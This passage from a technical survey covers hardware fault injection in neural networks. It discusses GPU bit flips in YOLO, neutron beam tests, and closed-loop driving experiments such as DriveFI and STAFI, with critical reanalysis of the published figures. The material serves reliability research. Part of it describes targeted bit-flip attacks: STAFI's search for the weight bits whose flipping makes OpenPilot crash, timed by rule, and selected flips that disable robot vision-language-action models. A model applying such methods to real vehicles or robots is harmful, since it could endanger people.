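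For HOG, the researchers also paused the program with a debugger and replaced variables with random values. They compared the boxes from the faulty and fault-free runs, counting two boxes as a match if their IoU was at least 0.5. A fault had a major impact if any fault-free box disappeared or if more than 10% of the faulty boxes matched no fault-free box. Under this rule, a fault that removes a false detection present in the fault-free run counts as missing a pedestrian.

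| Step of HOG | Major impact, random value in a variable | Major impact, faulty instruction output |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing the image | 20% | 0% |
| Normalizing the histograms | 15.6% | 0.94% |
| Classifying | 0.96% | 0% |

The harmful faults in the resizing step all hit colour parameters, which the debugger could overwrite directly. SASSIFI altered only intermediate results, and those errors disappeared before they could affect the bounding boxes. A crude software error model can therefore make faults look much more dangerous than they are. However, some of the low rates are based on very few events. A rate of 0.02%, for example, is one of 5,000 injected faults.

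### Vulnerable layers in YOLO

In their 2018 study, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues also calculated YOLO's layer vulnerability factor, the share of faults in a layer that silently change the network's output. The factor fell in the layers before each of the four max-pooling layers and rose again after them. This agrees with the software experiments on image classifiers, in which pooling masked many faults.

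Results for fully connected layers conflict. In the 2017 simulations by Li and colleagues, faults in AlexNet did the most harm in those layers, but in YOLO, faults at the input of the two fully connected layers caused no silent errors. This may be because most of YOLO's outputs describe empty parts of the image, and the confidence filter removes them.

A layer's vulnerability factor also doesn't measure how often a particle hits that layer's computation. Convolutional layers took 91% of YOLO's running time and fully connected layers 2%. If faults strike evenly over time, a layer that takes 5% of the running time and in which 3% of faults matter contributes more errors (0.15% of all faults) than a layer that takes 1% of the time and in which 10% matter (0.10%).

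### How one fault corrupts a whole layer

Bolchini and colleagues used SASSIFI to find out how a single flipped bit affects a layer's output. They tested eleven of YOLOv3's operations one at a time on a small Kepler GPU, flipping bits in the registers and memory that one thread used. Of 360,000 faults, 137,004 corrupted the output. They then sorted the corrupted outputs by the positions of the wrong values.

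| Pattern of wrong values | Three convolutions | Batch normalization | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value | 41–51% | 77.8% | 90.3% |
| Several values in one row of a feature map | 12–19% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| The same position in several feature maps ("bullet wake") | 21–33% | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| Bullet wake plus part of a row ("shattered glass") | 12–16% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| No regular pattern | 0.2–1.8% | 4.1% | 7.9% |

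In an addition, each thread computes its own value, so an error usually affects only that value. A convolution runs as a large matrix multiplication in which threads share data, so one wrong value can corrupt many results. Roughly half or more of the corrupted convolution outputs had several wrong values, whereas a typical PyTorch injector changes one activation at a time.

For most operations, 70% to 97% of the faults that corrupted the output gave values within 1 of the correct ones. Injecting random numbers may therefore make the errors too large, while flipping one bit of one activation produces too few wrong values.

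The researchers built these patterns into CLASSES, a simulator that corrupts a layer's output directly, so it doesn't need SASSIFI for each run. CLASSES reproduced the 137,004 corruptions in about 15 hours, compared with 92 hours for a hybrid that used SASSIFI only for the affected operation. The researchers counted an output as usable if it listed the same objects as the fault-free run, and by this measure CLASSES and SASSIFI agreed on 98.72% of the outcomes.

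This agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how many outputs were usable. If 97% were usable under each tool, two unrelated simulators would agree about 94% of the time by chance. The comparison also reused the same faults the researchers had used to derive the patterns. SASSIFI cannot inject faults into hidden circuits such as the scheduler.

### Stuck bits inside a GPU

In *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs*, Guerrero-Balaguera, Galasso and colleagues (2022) adapted NVBitFI to inject permanent faults. To imitate a stuck register bit, their tool selects a streaming multiprocessor, a thread, a register and a bit, then forces that bit to 0 or 1 whenever an instruction in that thread writes to the register. To imitate a faulty arithmetic unit, it flips a bit in the result of every instruction that uses the unit.

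| Network and faulty part | Crash or hang | Wrong label | Changed scores, same label | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, registers, Jetson Nano | 74.8% | 2.7% | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| LeNet, registers, RTX 3060 Ti | 64.1% | 0.5% | 16.5% | 18.9% |
| AlexNet, registers, RTX 3060 Ti | 63.4% | 2.7% | 15.3% | 18.7% |
| LeNet, integer unit | 24.8% | 2.2% | 6.4% | 66.6% |
| LeNet, floating-point unit | 4.0% | 0.6% | 3.9% | 91.6% |
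| LeNet, special function unit | 16.9% | 10.4% | 3.0% | 69.7% |

The Jetson Nano has one streaming multiprocessor (SM), so the whole network runs on the faulty one. The RTX 3060 Ti has 38, which probably explains why fewer of its register faults led to a wrong label. Faults in the special function unit, which calculates functions such as exponentials, changed the label most often.

These results look very different from those for stuck weights. In the LeNet campaign by Ruospo and colleagues, at least half of the faults had no effect because the weight bit already held the value it was stuck at. But a register receives many different values, so a stuck bit is likely to be wrong for at least one of them. Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues tested only the first ten registers, which they chose by how often the networks used them, so the average over all registers should be lower. They consider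 their results for the arithmetic units optimistic because only one bit changed at a time.

A crash at least reveals that a fault has occurred. Restarting the program usually restores normal operation after a particle strike, but if the fault is permanent, the program is likely to crash again.

### Simulating the circuit

Engineers design chips by writing a register-transfer-level description, which specifies every register and the logic that computes its next value in each clock cycle. A simulator can run the description, flip any bit in any cycle and record how the error spreads.

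Jonckers and colleagues did this for an accelerator built around a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add units in which the weights stay in place while activations move across. The units multiply 8-bit numbers but add the products in 32-bit registers. A rounding stage then shifts each sum right, which discards its lowest bits, and clips the result to the 8-bit range.

If the shift is eight places, flips in the lowest eight bits of the sum have almost no effect, and flips in the next seven change the result by 1 to 64 steps. Flips in the remaining 17 bits push the result to one end of the 8-bit range. More than half of the flips therefore produce an extreme value, even though the network is described as 8-bit. An experimenter who instead flips a random bit in a stored 8-bit activation has only a one-in-eight chance of changing the value by 128 steps.

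The simulations found the same weakness. In a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, up to about 25% of bit flips in the accumulator, the register that collects the sums, changed the predicted class. Flips in the array's 8-bit registers and in the rounding stage rarely did. In LeNet, nearly 18% of flips in the pooling register changed the output scores, but almost none changed the class. Designers could use such results to protect the wide registers first, a priority that software experiments on activations would not reveal.

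Register-transfer-level (RTL) fault injection is slow. In *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger*, Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues (2026) studied a neural network that filters data at the Belle II particle-physics experiment. Injecting one fault per run into each of the network's 211,245 signals would have taken about 488 days, even with parallel simulations. They injected many faults per run instead, so their results identify the weakest parts of the design but do not measure how often it would fail in service.

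They also point out that Jonckers and colleagues did not count crashes and hangs. Their own campaign counted stalls and malformed outputs instead of wrong answers. The estimated mean time to failure was 110.4 microseconds with the existing checks and 44.1 microseconds when they also monitored the connections between stages. A stage can fail long before the failure shows in the output, so experiments that record only outputs, including beam tests, may detect some failures late.

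Engineers can get even more detail by simulating individual logic gates. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in a reduced version of an Nvidia data-centre GPU that had two streaming multiprocessors. The campaign took more than three million simulator hours, even though it ran only 63 small test programs, such as additions and matrix multiplications, and no complete neural network.

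About 25,000 combinations of fault and program produced silent errors, with some 600 million wrong values. Half of these values were zero, and only 1% were infinite or invalid. Fewer than 40% of the remaining corrupted values differed from the correct value by a single bit. Exponent bits flipped less often than fraction bits, so an injector that flips all bits with equal probability produces too many huge errors for this kind of fault. It also corrupts too few values at once, since faults in the control circuits often corrupted 20% to 75% of a streaming multiprocessor's output.

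The average silent error involved about 24,000 wrong values, and a fault that corrupts millions of values affects these percentages far more than one that corrupts ten. Zeros may also be less common in a real network. Tung and colleagues attribute many of them to calculations that never ran, which left the memory at its initial value of zero. In a car, that memory might still hold results from an earlier layer or camera frame.

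### Counting errors in a neutron beam

A beam test exposes the actual chip to neutrons while it runs the network. The neutrons can strike any circuit in the exposed area, including those that no injector can reach. But the experimenter doesn't know where or when a fault occurred, and can't detect masked faults.

*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of GPUs at ChipIR in the United Kingdom and LANSCE in the United States, which both produce neutrons with a range of energies similar to that of atmospheric neutrons. A watchdog program restarted the network when it stopped responding, and a remote switch restarted the whole computer if necessary. Each restart begins a new software session, which can change how results are rounded, so experimenters should check that the golden (fault-free)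 output still applies.

The beam delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with 13 per square centimetre per hour at sea level. One hour in the beam equals about 970 million hours, or 110,000 years, of natural exposure. The error rate was still below one per 1,000 executions, so two particles were unlikely to corrupt the same inference. This matters because two strikes at once would practically never happen in a car.

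The calculation of a FIT rate begins with the fluence, the total number of neutrons that cross each square centimetre. Dividing the number of errors by the fluence gives the cross-section, which is the area of an imaginary target in which every neutron causes an error. Multiplying this by the natural flux and by a billion hours gives the FIT rate:

FIT = (errors ÷ fluence) × 13 × 10^9

Suppose a GPU runs for 24 hours in the beam and produces 60 silent errors, 16 of them critical. The fluence is 3.5 million × 86,400 seconds, or about 3.0 × 10^11 neutrons per square centimetre. The cross-section is 60 ÷ (3.0 × 10^11), or 2.0 × 10^−10 square centimetres. The rate of silent errors is about 2.6 FIT, of which critical errors account for about 0.7 FIT.

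The test produced only 16 critical errors, so the estimated rate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 1.1 FIT. Even if the test had produced no critical errors, the 95% upper bound would be 0.13 FIT, by the rule of three (3/n).

A beam experiment directly measures the product λ × c in the hazard rate formula, but not λ or c separately, because the number of faults that occurred is unknown. The result also covers only faults caused by neutrons, not those caused by ageing, low voltage or radioactive packaging.

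### Neutron results for YOLO, Faster R-CNN and ResNet

The 2022 beam study tested YOLOv1, Faster R-CNN and the classifier ResNet on an Nvidia Tesla K40 GPU (Kepler generation), and YOLOv3 on a Tesla V100 (the later Volta generation). Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues call a silent error tolerable if it changes the numbers but leaves the classification or detection intact, and critical otherwise. They published only relative rates to protect business information, so readers can't compare the results with a limit such as 10 FIT.

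Crashes and hangs outnumbered silent errors in every configuration. Faster R-CNN and ResNet had up to five times as many crashes and hangs as YOLO, and more than ten times as many silent errors. Rech, one of the researchers, argues in lecture slides on earlier beam tests that crashes are easier to handle because the system detects that something has happened.

This ranking seems to contradict the software experiments by Qutub and colleagues, in which Faster R-CNN had the lowest rate of silent errors, but the two sets of experiments used different measures. The software experiments measured errors per injected fault, while the beam tests measured errors per hour, which also depends on how much of the chip a program uses. The three networks in the Kepler tests also ran on different software frameworks, so the differences may not come from the networks alone.

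Similarly, YOLOv3 had fewer silent errors per hour in 16-bit than in 32-bit floating point because it used less hardware. But single bit flips injected into instruction outputs corrupted YOLOv3's output more often in the 16-bit version (9.3% of flips) than in the 32-bit version (2.9%).

Error-correcting memory (ECC) did little to reduce critical errors. On the K40, turning ECC on raised the critical share of silent errors from 8% to 61% in YOLOv1 and from 5% to 25% in Faster R-CNN. A higher share does not by itself mean more critical errors, since ECC also removes many tolerable ones. Whether critical errors increased can be checked using the total silent error rate, which the paper reports as "21% less" with ECC for YOLOv1 and 13.6% less for Faster R-CNN.

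| Network | Critical errors with ECC, relative to without, if the total fell *by* the stated percentage | The same, if the total fell *to* the stated percentage |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | 6.0 times | 1.6 times |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.3 times | 0.7 times |

ECC seems unlikely to multiply critical errors by four or six. The wording is probably a mistake for "21% of" and "13.6% of", which would leave the rate of critical errors roughly unchanged and fit the paper's conclusion.

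Matrix multiplication makes up 70% to 86% of these networks' operations, and tests of it suggest why ECC helps so little. ECC corrected most errors that affected a single value or a line of the output matrix, but it could not correct those that filled a rectangular block, which the researchers attribute to faults in scheduling or synchronizing threads. Blocks of wrong values are also more likely to persist through later layers. The team could test the V100 only with ECC on because its memory is so close to the processor. On the V100, 21% of silent errors in YOLOv3 were critical in 16-bit floating point and 27% in 32-bit.

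### Reproducing the beam in software

To find out which software errors resemble those from the beam, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues extended NVBitFI to corrupt all 32 threads of a warp at once, as a scheduler fault can. They injected 2,000 faults of each kind into YOLOv3. The table below counts every corrupted output for the flipped bit and the zeros, but only the critical ones for the random values.

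| Error in the instruction output | 16-bit | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| One flipped bit | 9.3% | 2.9% |
| Zero in all threads of a warp | 13.7% | 4.0% |
| Random value in one thread | 26.9% | 39.0% |
| Random value in all threads of a warp | 45.7% | 50.1% |

The 2.9% for a flipped bit in 32-bit arithmetic is not far from the 0.4% to 1.8% of activation faults that caused silent errors in the experiments of Qutub and colleagues. Injecting faults into the GPU's instructions instead of the framework thus changes little as long as the error is a single flipped bit. The kind of error matters much more. When the researchers pooled all four kinds, critical errors were 3.53 times as common as with bit flips alone in 16-bit arithmetic and 8.66 times as common in 32-bit. They found the pooled result very close to the beam experiment's and concluded that single-bit injection is unrealistic.

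The match may be less close than it appears. The beam percentages are shares of silent errors, because beam experiments cannot detect masked faults, whereas the injection percentages appear to be shares of all injected faults. The researchers also injected faults only into video frames that had already produced critical errors under the beam, and these frames may be unusually sensitive.

The match also depends on the mix of fault kinds, which the beam test does not show. Injecting equal numbers of each kind gives an average of about 24% in the 32-bit column. If 70% of faults were single flips and each of the other kinds made up 10%, the average would be about 11%. The random values may also be too extreme. If they are random 32-bit patterns, about half exceed 2 in magnitude, whereas most errors in the campaign by Bolchini and colleagues were smaller than 1.

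The pattern of errors is stronger evidence against single-bit injection than the factor of 8.66. Neutrons usually corrupted several values of a matrix product, whereas a flipped bit in an instruction's output always corrupted exactly one. Bolchini and colleagues did get many wrong values from single flips, probably because they also corrupted data shared between threads, while the beam team flipped bits only in the results of calculations. A single flipped bit can therefore be realistic if it occurs deep enough in the processor, but flipping one bit in a finished activation does not reproduce the spread of errors across several values.

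### Newer chips and vision transformers

The K40 and V100 are several generations old, and more recent beam tests have used other hardware and networks. In *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) exposed the Edge TPU, Google's small, low-power accelerator, to neutrons while it ran vision transformers. Larger and more complex models had more errors, according to *Testing the robustness of new AI technology for image processing*, an article from ISIS, the laboratory that operates ChipIR. This agrees with the beam results for GPUs, where programs that used more hardware failed more often.

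The article equates the exposure with more than 258 billion years at the natural flux in New York City. At the beam intensity given above, one chip would need more than two million hours of beam time to reach that exposure. The unit may be a mistake, since 258 billion hours would correspond to about 266 hours of beam time.

*Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* covers 12 vision transformers on two generations of Nvidia GPUs. It combines more than 70 hours of beam tests with over 600 hours of software simulation, because detailed simulations of the processor could take years to produce enough data for models of this size. The beam tests help identify realistic errors, and the software simulations then show how those errors spread through a network.

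Beam tests can also reveal failures that an injection campaign did not include. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) tested a spiking neural network, which communicates in brief pulses, on a programmable chip. The network read handwritten digits with about 82% accuracy and remained stable in runs of about 20 minutes, but its accuracy suddenly collapsed in two of six runs of about four hours. The paper suggests that faults outside the memory for the network's connections may be responsible. The simulations had injected faults only into that memory. At a rate of two collapses in 24 hours, a 20-minute run would have about a 3% chance of showing one, so the stable short runs are weak evidence that such collapses do not occur.

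Tracing a beam failure to its cause requires records from inside the computation. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes a test of the classifier ResNet-20 on a programmable chip, using protons instead of neutrons and a fixed set of ten images. The researchers recorded two output errors but had not saved the class scores or any intermediate results, so they could not reconstruct how either error had spread. The error rate is also very uncertain because it is based on only two errors, and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is about 30 times the lower end.

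## Closed-loop driving experiments

In the experiments described so far, the network's output did not affect its next input. If a detector missed a pedestrian in a recorded video, the next frame was the same, even if a real car would by then have braked or hit someone. In a closed-loop experiment, the output steers, accelerates or brakes a simulated vehicle, and the simulator generates the next camera image from the vehicle's new position. The experimenter can therefore count collisions as well as changed bounding boxes.

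### How driving absorbs an error or lets it build up

An error can disappear at several stages before it affects the car's path. A corrupted activation lasts for only one frame. Tracking software keeps an object on its list for a while after the detector loses it. Sensor fusion, which combines camera data with radar or laser scans, can make up for one bad reading, and the controller smooths abrupt changes in throttle and steering. If the car does speed up, it can still brake once the outputs are correct again.

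A persistent error can outlast all of these safeguards. If a fault points a car travelling at 35 mph (15.6 metres per second) 2 degrees away from the direction of its lane, the car drifts sideways at about 0.54 metres per second. If the error lasts for one frame at 30 frames a second, the car drifts less than 2 centimetres. If the error persists and the car started 0.9 metres from the lane marking, the car leaves its lane in about 1.7 seconds.

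The traffic around the car matters as much as the duration. In an example from Jha and colleagues, a car on a motorway has 20 metres more than it needs to stop safely, until another vehicle cuts in and reduces the margin to 2 metres. A fault at that moment raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashes. At 33.5 metres per second, the car covers 2 metres in 0.06 seconds. If the fault had occurred a few seconds earlier, the car would probably have had room to recover.

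Closed-loop studies therefore usually record dangerous situations as well as crashes. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines two hazards and the accident each can cause. Following another vehicle too closely can result in a forward collision, and leaving the lane can result in a side collision.

### Why fault-free runs need repeating

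A closed-loop simulation rarely runs the same way twice, even without a fault. The simulator and the driving software are separate programs that exchange data, so a small difference in timing can shift the car slightly and change every later image. A single fault-free run, or golden run, is therefore a poor reference for measuring the effects of a fault.

In *Kayotee*, Jha, Tsai and colleagues (2019) account for variation between runs by repeating the fault-free run and recording the range of each monitored value, such as speed or steering. They count a fault as having an effect only if a value falls outside the range expected from the fault-free runs, or if the software crashes or hangs. Hazards need a similar baseline, which is the share of fault-free runs that end in a hazard. Only hazards in excess of that share can be attributed to faults.

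### AVFI, Kayotee and DriveFI

A group at the University of Illinois, joined by Nvidia researchers for the second and third tools, built three early fault injectors for whole driving systems. The first, *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018), used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A convolutional network trained by imitation turned images from the car's single front camera directly into driving commands. AVFI could corrupt sensor data, hardware values, network weights and the timing of messages. It measured how many trips the car completed, its traffic violations and accidents per kilometre, and the time from an injection to a violation.

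The published results cover only sensor faults and delays. When Jha and colleagues delayed the network's output to the car's controls, violations per kilometre rose significantly. The longest delay they mention is 30 frames, or 2 seconds at the simulator's 15 frames a second. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time.

Kayotee applied the method to Nvidia's driving software and simulator. One injector flipped bits in the results of GPU instructions, and another overwrote the outputs of software modules, for example by making a detected object disappear. A run counted as unsafe if the car needed more distance to stop than it had before a collision, or if its distance from the lane centre changed by more than 0.5 metres. The paper gives no numerical results because Nvidia's software is proprietary.

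Researchers used DriveFI, the third tool, to test two systems, Nvidia's DriveAV on motorways and Baidu's Apollo 3.0 in a simulated city. They counted a hazard when the car came within 1 metre of the nearest object in its path or crossed out of its lane. They ran each scenario 50 times without a fault and saw no hazards. By the 3/n rule, the hazard rate without faults could still be as high as 6% in a given scenario.

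The next experiment flipped random bits in GPU instruction outputs on DriveAV, with one fault in each of 2,400 runs. About 1.9% of the faults silently changed a throttle, brake or steering command, and 7.35% crashed or hung the software. None of the faults led to a hazard, so the hazard rate for such faults is probably below 0.13%. The paper also reports that 0.02% of faults caused an object to be misclassified, but that would be less than one run in 2,400, so the figure probably refers to video frames.

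Longer errors were harder to recover from. In one DriveAV run, the tool corrupted the throttle in 30 consecutive frames. The car sped up, then braked more than in the fault-free run until it had cancelled the effect. In an Apollo run, a throttle error of the same length came too late for the car to stop in time.

To rank Apollo's outputs by vulnerability, the researchers counted the faulty runs in which the car came closer to an object, or strayed further from the lane centre, than in any fault-free (golden) run. This happened in 46% of runs with corrupted steering, 43% with corrupted lane types and 7% with a corrupted throttle. After 50 golden runs, the next golden run still has a 2% to 4% chance of coming closer or straying further than all of them. The steering rate is far above this baseline, but the throttle rate is only slightly above it.

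### Did Bayesian selection beat random injection?

DriveFI's best-known result comes from a guided search that looks for moments at which a single bad value is dangerous. The search uses the car's safety margin:

margin = distance the car can travel without hitting anything − distance it needs to stop

The tool first runs a scenario without faults and records the software's main variables in every frame. A Bayesian network, a statistical model of how these variables depend on one another and on the previous frame, then predicts the car's motion after each possible fault. If a fault would reduce a positive margin to zero or below, the tool tests that fault in the simulator.

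There were 41 types of fault, such as setting the throttle to its maximum or removing an obstacle. Each scenario had 2,400 frames, so there were 98,400 possible faults per scenario and 295,200 across the three Apollo scenarios. The search selected 561 of them, and 460 of those caused a hazard in simulation.

The paper reports a speed-up of 3,690 times by comparing the four hours it took to select faults with the 615 days needed to simulate every fault in one scenario. Simulating every fault in all three scenarios would take 1,845 days, and simulating the selected faults took 54 hours on top of the four hours of selection. Comparing these totals gives a speed-up of about 760 times.

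Several weeks of random injection reportedly found no hazards. The results show that random injection is an inefficient way to find hazards, but they do not compare it with the Bayesian search on the same faults and software. The 460 hazards are about one in 640 of the possible faults, so 5,000 random draws from the same list should have found about eight. The researchers ran 5,000 random experiments, but these seem to include the 2,400 GPU bit flips, most of which never changed a driving command. The GPU flips also ran only on DriveAV, while the Bayesian search ran only on Apollo.

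The selected faults do show when the car was vulnerable. Only 68 of 7,200 frames contained a dangerous single fault, typically when a pedestrian first entered the software's model of the scene, when the car began to brake, or in turns with no vehicle ahead to follow. The search found no dangerous faults in one scenario, where no other vehicle was in the car's lane. None of the selected faults corrupted the camera's object classification alone, though 15% corrupted the object class after sensor fusion. A fault in one perception network may therefore do little harm if another sensor sees the same object.

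### STAFI: searching for harmful bits

Zhao and colleagues' tool, STAFI, looks for dangerous bits in a network's stored weights, whereas DriveFI's search overwrote the outputs of software modules. STAFI targets Supercombo, the network in comma.ai's OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that needs constant human supervision. Supercombo estimates the lane, the vehicle ahead and the path the car should take, and other software converts these estimates into steering and acceleration.

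Zhao and colleagues flip two bits at a time, for which they count more than 53 billion possible locations in a production system. To narrow the search, they first score each weight on recorded drives:

importance = (gradient × weight)²

The gradient measures how strongly a small change in the weight affects the error in the predicted path. The search keeps the 100 weights with the highest scores. It then flips candidate bits one by one and measures how far the predicted path moves in a chosen direction, such as forward for unwanted acceleration or sideways for unwanted steering. It keeps the bit with the largest effect and repeats this to find the second. Because nearly all the harmful bits were sign or exponent bits, the search covers only the upper 16 bits of each weight, which leaves 1,600 candidates per round.

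A separate rule determines when to inject the fault. It triggers acceleration faults when the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead and the headway, the gap divided by the car's speed, falls below a threshold such as 2.5 seconds. It triggers steering faults when the car is moving fast enough and is close to the lane boundary on the side towards which the fault will steer. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh, 2018), an earlier study of OpenPilot, also derived injection moments from a hazard analysis and found more hazards than with random injection, though it corrupted sensor data instead of weights.

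All four of STAFI's scenarios begin with the car travelling at 35 mph, 50 metres behind another vehicle (a headway of 3.2 seconds). Depending on the scenario, the car then follows a curve, slows to 20 mph at an intersection, stops for an obstacle or has another vehicle cut in. The researchers tested five kinds of fault (acceleration, steering left or right, and acceleration combined with either) 20 times each per scenario, for a total of 400 runs of up to 60 seconds in CARLA.

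| Flipped bits | Time of injection | Following too closely | Leaving the lane | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fault-free) | None | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Chosen by rule | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| In the 20 most important weights | Random | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Found by search | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
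| Found by search | Chosen by rule | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

### What the STAFI results mean

The car left its lane in 1% of runs with random faults and equally often with no fault. Without the fault-free runs, an experimenter would have blamed these lane departures on bit flips. The car followed too closely in two of the 400 runs with random faults (0.5%), which is too few to distinguish from the fault-free result of zero.

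The noise floor also affects the paper's headline claim that STAFI finds 29.56 times as many critical faults as the strongest baseline. The figure matches the sum of the two hazard rates for searched bits at chosen times (118.25%) divided by the sum for the 20 most important weights at random times (4%). The baseline's 4% includes the 1% lane-departure rate of fault-free runs, and subtracting that 1% from both sums raises the ratio to 39. Neither ratio compares numbers of distinct faults. On the same recorded drives, the search should return the same two bits each time for a given kind of fault, so the 400 runs may have tested as few as five pairs of bits.

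The choice of bits mattered far more than the timing. With bits found by search, the timing rule raised the share of runs ending in a collision only from 80.5% to 85.5%, although it shortened the average time to a hazard from 6.5 to 3.6 seconds. A corrupted weight stays in memory until a dangerous moment arrives. The "random" times also made collisions more likely, because they fell between 20 and 40 seconds into the run, when the car was moving fast and had come closer to the vehicle ahead. Timing mattered more in DriveFI, where each selected fault lasted only one frame.

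The random baseline may understate the harm that random bit flips can do. According to the paper, all the baselines flipped sign bits, whereas the search could also flip exponent bits, which can do far more damage. Two bits chosen at random would include a top exponent bit about 6% of the time. In the video experiments by Qutub and colleagues, a weight with that bit stuck at 1 nearly always caused a persistent ghost object.

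Zhao and colleagues chose double flips because SECDED memory cannot correct two flips in one word. It would still report them, and it would correct two flips in separate words, so the results apply mainly to memory without error correction.

The search shows that flipping two bits can be enough to make the car crash, but it does not measure how often this would happen on the road. If every pair of bits were equally likely to flip, a double flip would hit a particular pair once in 53 billion times. Other pairs may be just as dangerous, but a search for the worst bits does not count them.

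Faults that steered the car to the right caused the fastest failures, making it leave its lane in every run, after 1.32 seconds on average. *Kayotee* cites 1.75 seconds for an alert driver to perceive a hazard and another 0.75 to 1 second to react, so the car would have left its lane before a supervising driver responded.

The main experiments used OpenPilot 0.8.9, from 2021. Zhao and colleagues also tested version 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network and 16-bit weights, but only with acceleration faults in two scenarios. The car followed too closely in 35% of these runs and had a forward collision in 27.5%. Neither happened in the fault-free runs. The newer network is therefore also vulnerable to faults in bits chosen by search, but 20 runs per scenario are too few to show whether it is more robust than the old one.

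### Injecting the errors a planner would receive

Another approach is to skip the network and corrupt the list of objects that it passes to the planning software. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) did this for a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights. They removed vehicles, added false ones, shifted positions, blanked out part of the view or delayed the information. The experiment shows what such errors would do to the car, but not how often a hardware fault causes them.

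The study has an unusually large baseline of 8,695 runs without injected errors, alongside 9,661 with them. The baseline runs still included ordinary sensor noise, and the car crashed in about 1% of them. Injected errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09. About a third of the collisions in the injected runs would therefore have happened anyway, and attributing them all to the injected errors would overstate the effect by half.

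| Injected error | Odds of a collision compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 times |
| Blind region | 4.92 times |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 times |
| Any type, intermittent | 2.34 times |
| Any type, permanent | 3.86 times |
| Any type, 5% probability | 1.00 times |
| Any type, 50% probability | 8.53 times |

In these experiments, missed vehicles were more dangerous than phantom ones, and permanent errors were more dangerous than intermittent ones. The same kind of error could raise or lower the risk of a collision depending on the scene. Hiding or inventing the first crossing vehicle multiplied the odds of a collision by about six, but hiding or inventing the third cut them to a quarter of the baseline, probably because of that vehicle's position.

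Nascimento and colleagues also measured how close the car came to other vehicles. The average minimum distance was 8.62 metres without injection and 7.02 metres with it, but the reduction was almost the same at an error probability of 1% (1.62 metres) as at 50% (1.77 metres). If the errors caused the reduction, it should have been much larger at 50%. Something else may have differed between the runs with and without injection, such as a delay from switching on the injection module. Running the module with an error probability of zero would test this.

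### Separate modules, end-to-end networks and robots

*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) uses a language model to write fault tests for driving software running on a real embedded Nvidia computer connected to CARLA, and compares them with tests written by hand. In both sets, register bit flips did the least harm in the perception module, more in planning and the most in control. DriveFI's search likewise chose throttle values and controller inputs most often. This ranking is per injected fault, so perception could still cause more failures per hour because it usually does most of the computing.

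The bit-flip tests covered only software with separate modules. For PilotNet, an end-to-end network that converts camera images directly into steering commands, Yuan and Kurdahi tested only lost camera frames. The table gives the share of successful runs in the hand-written tests.

| Software and manoeuvre | 1% of frames lost | 5% lost | 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate modules, following a vehicle | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
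| Separate modules, sharp turn | 100% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Separate modules, overtaking | 97.1% | 73.8% | 54.6% |
| PilotNet, keeping its lane | 100% | 94.2% | 90.3% |
| PilotNet, sharp turn | 98.4% | 92.6% | 84.6% |

A computer that restarts after a crash also loses frames, so these results are also relevant to detected faults. The effect of a restart would depend heavily on the manoeuvre. But the comparison gives no results for zero lost frames, so the failures in 2.9% of overtaking runs at the lowest loss rate could be partly or wholly noise.

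Experiments on robot arms show the same contrast between selected and random bits in a more recent kind of end-to-end network. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests networks that convert camera images and written instructions directly into movements. On one set of simulated tasks, three selected flips in 8-bit weights reduced the success rate from 88% to 0% over 50 runs, while 300 random flips did not reduce it. For networks with a different output stage, called a flow head, the attack needed roughly 100 to 300 selected flips. The size of the error in a single predicted movement did not reliably indicate whether the robot would fail its task, because later movements could correct the error or add to it.

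## Fault detectors and protections tested on both kinds of run

Most of the experiments described so far left the network unprotected. Engineers can add checks that catch corrupted values, or change the network so that corrupted values do less harm. Each method needs testing on faulty runs to measure its coverage, the share of critical errors it catches or repairs. It also needs testing on fault-free runs, because it can raise false alarms, reduce accuracy and slow inference in ordinary driving. Many papers measure coverage carefully but report little about these side effects.

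### Range restriction

Harmful bit flips usually produce values far outside a layer's normal range, so a simple protection is to raise an alarm when a value falls outside that range. To find the range, the engineer runs many images through the network without faults and records the smallest and largest activation in each monitored layer as the bounds T_low and T_up.

The software can also repair the value. Ranger, which Chen, Li and Pattabiraman introduced in 2020, moves it to the nearest bound:

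Ranger(x) = T_up if x > T_up; T_low if x < T_low; otherwise x

Clipping sets it to zero instead:

Clipper(x) = 0 if x > T_up or x < T_low; otherwise x

If T_up is 20, Ranger changes a corrupted activation of 1.7 × 10^38 to 20, and Clipper changes it to 0. The difference matters most for weight faults, because one bad weight can push an entire feature map above the bound. In a 56 by 56 map, Ranger could leave all 3,136 values at 20, as if the feature were strongly present everywhere in the image. Clipper would set them all to 0, which is like removing one of dozens of filters.

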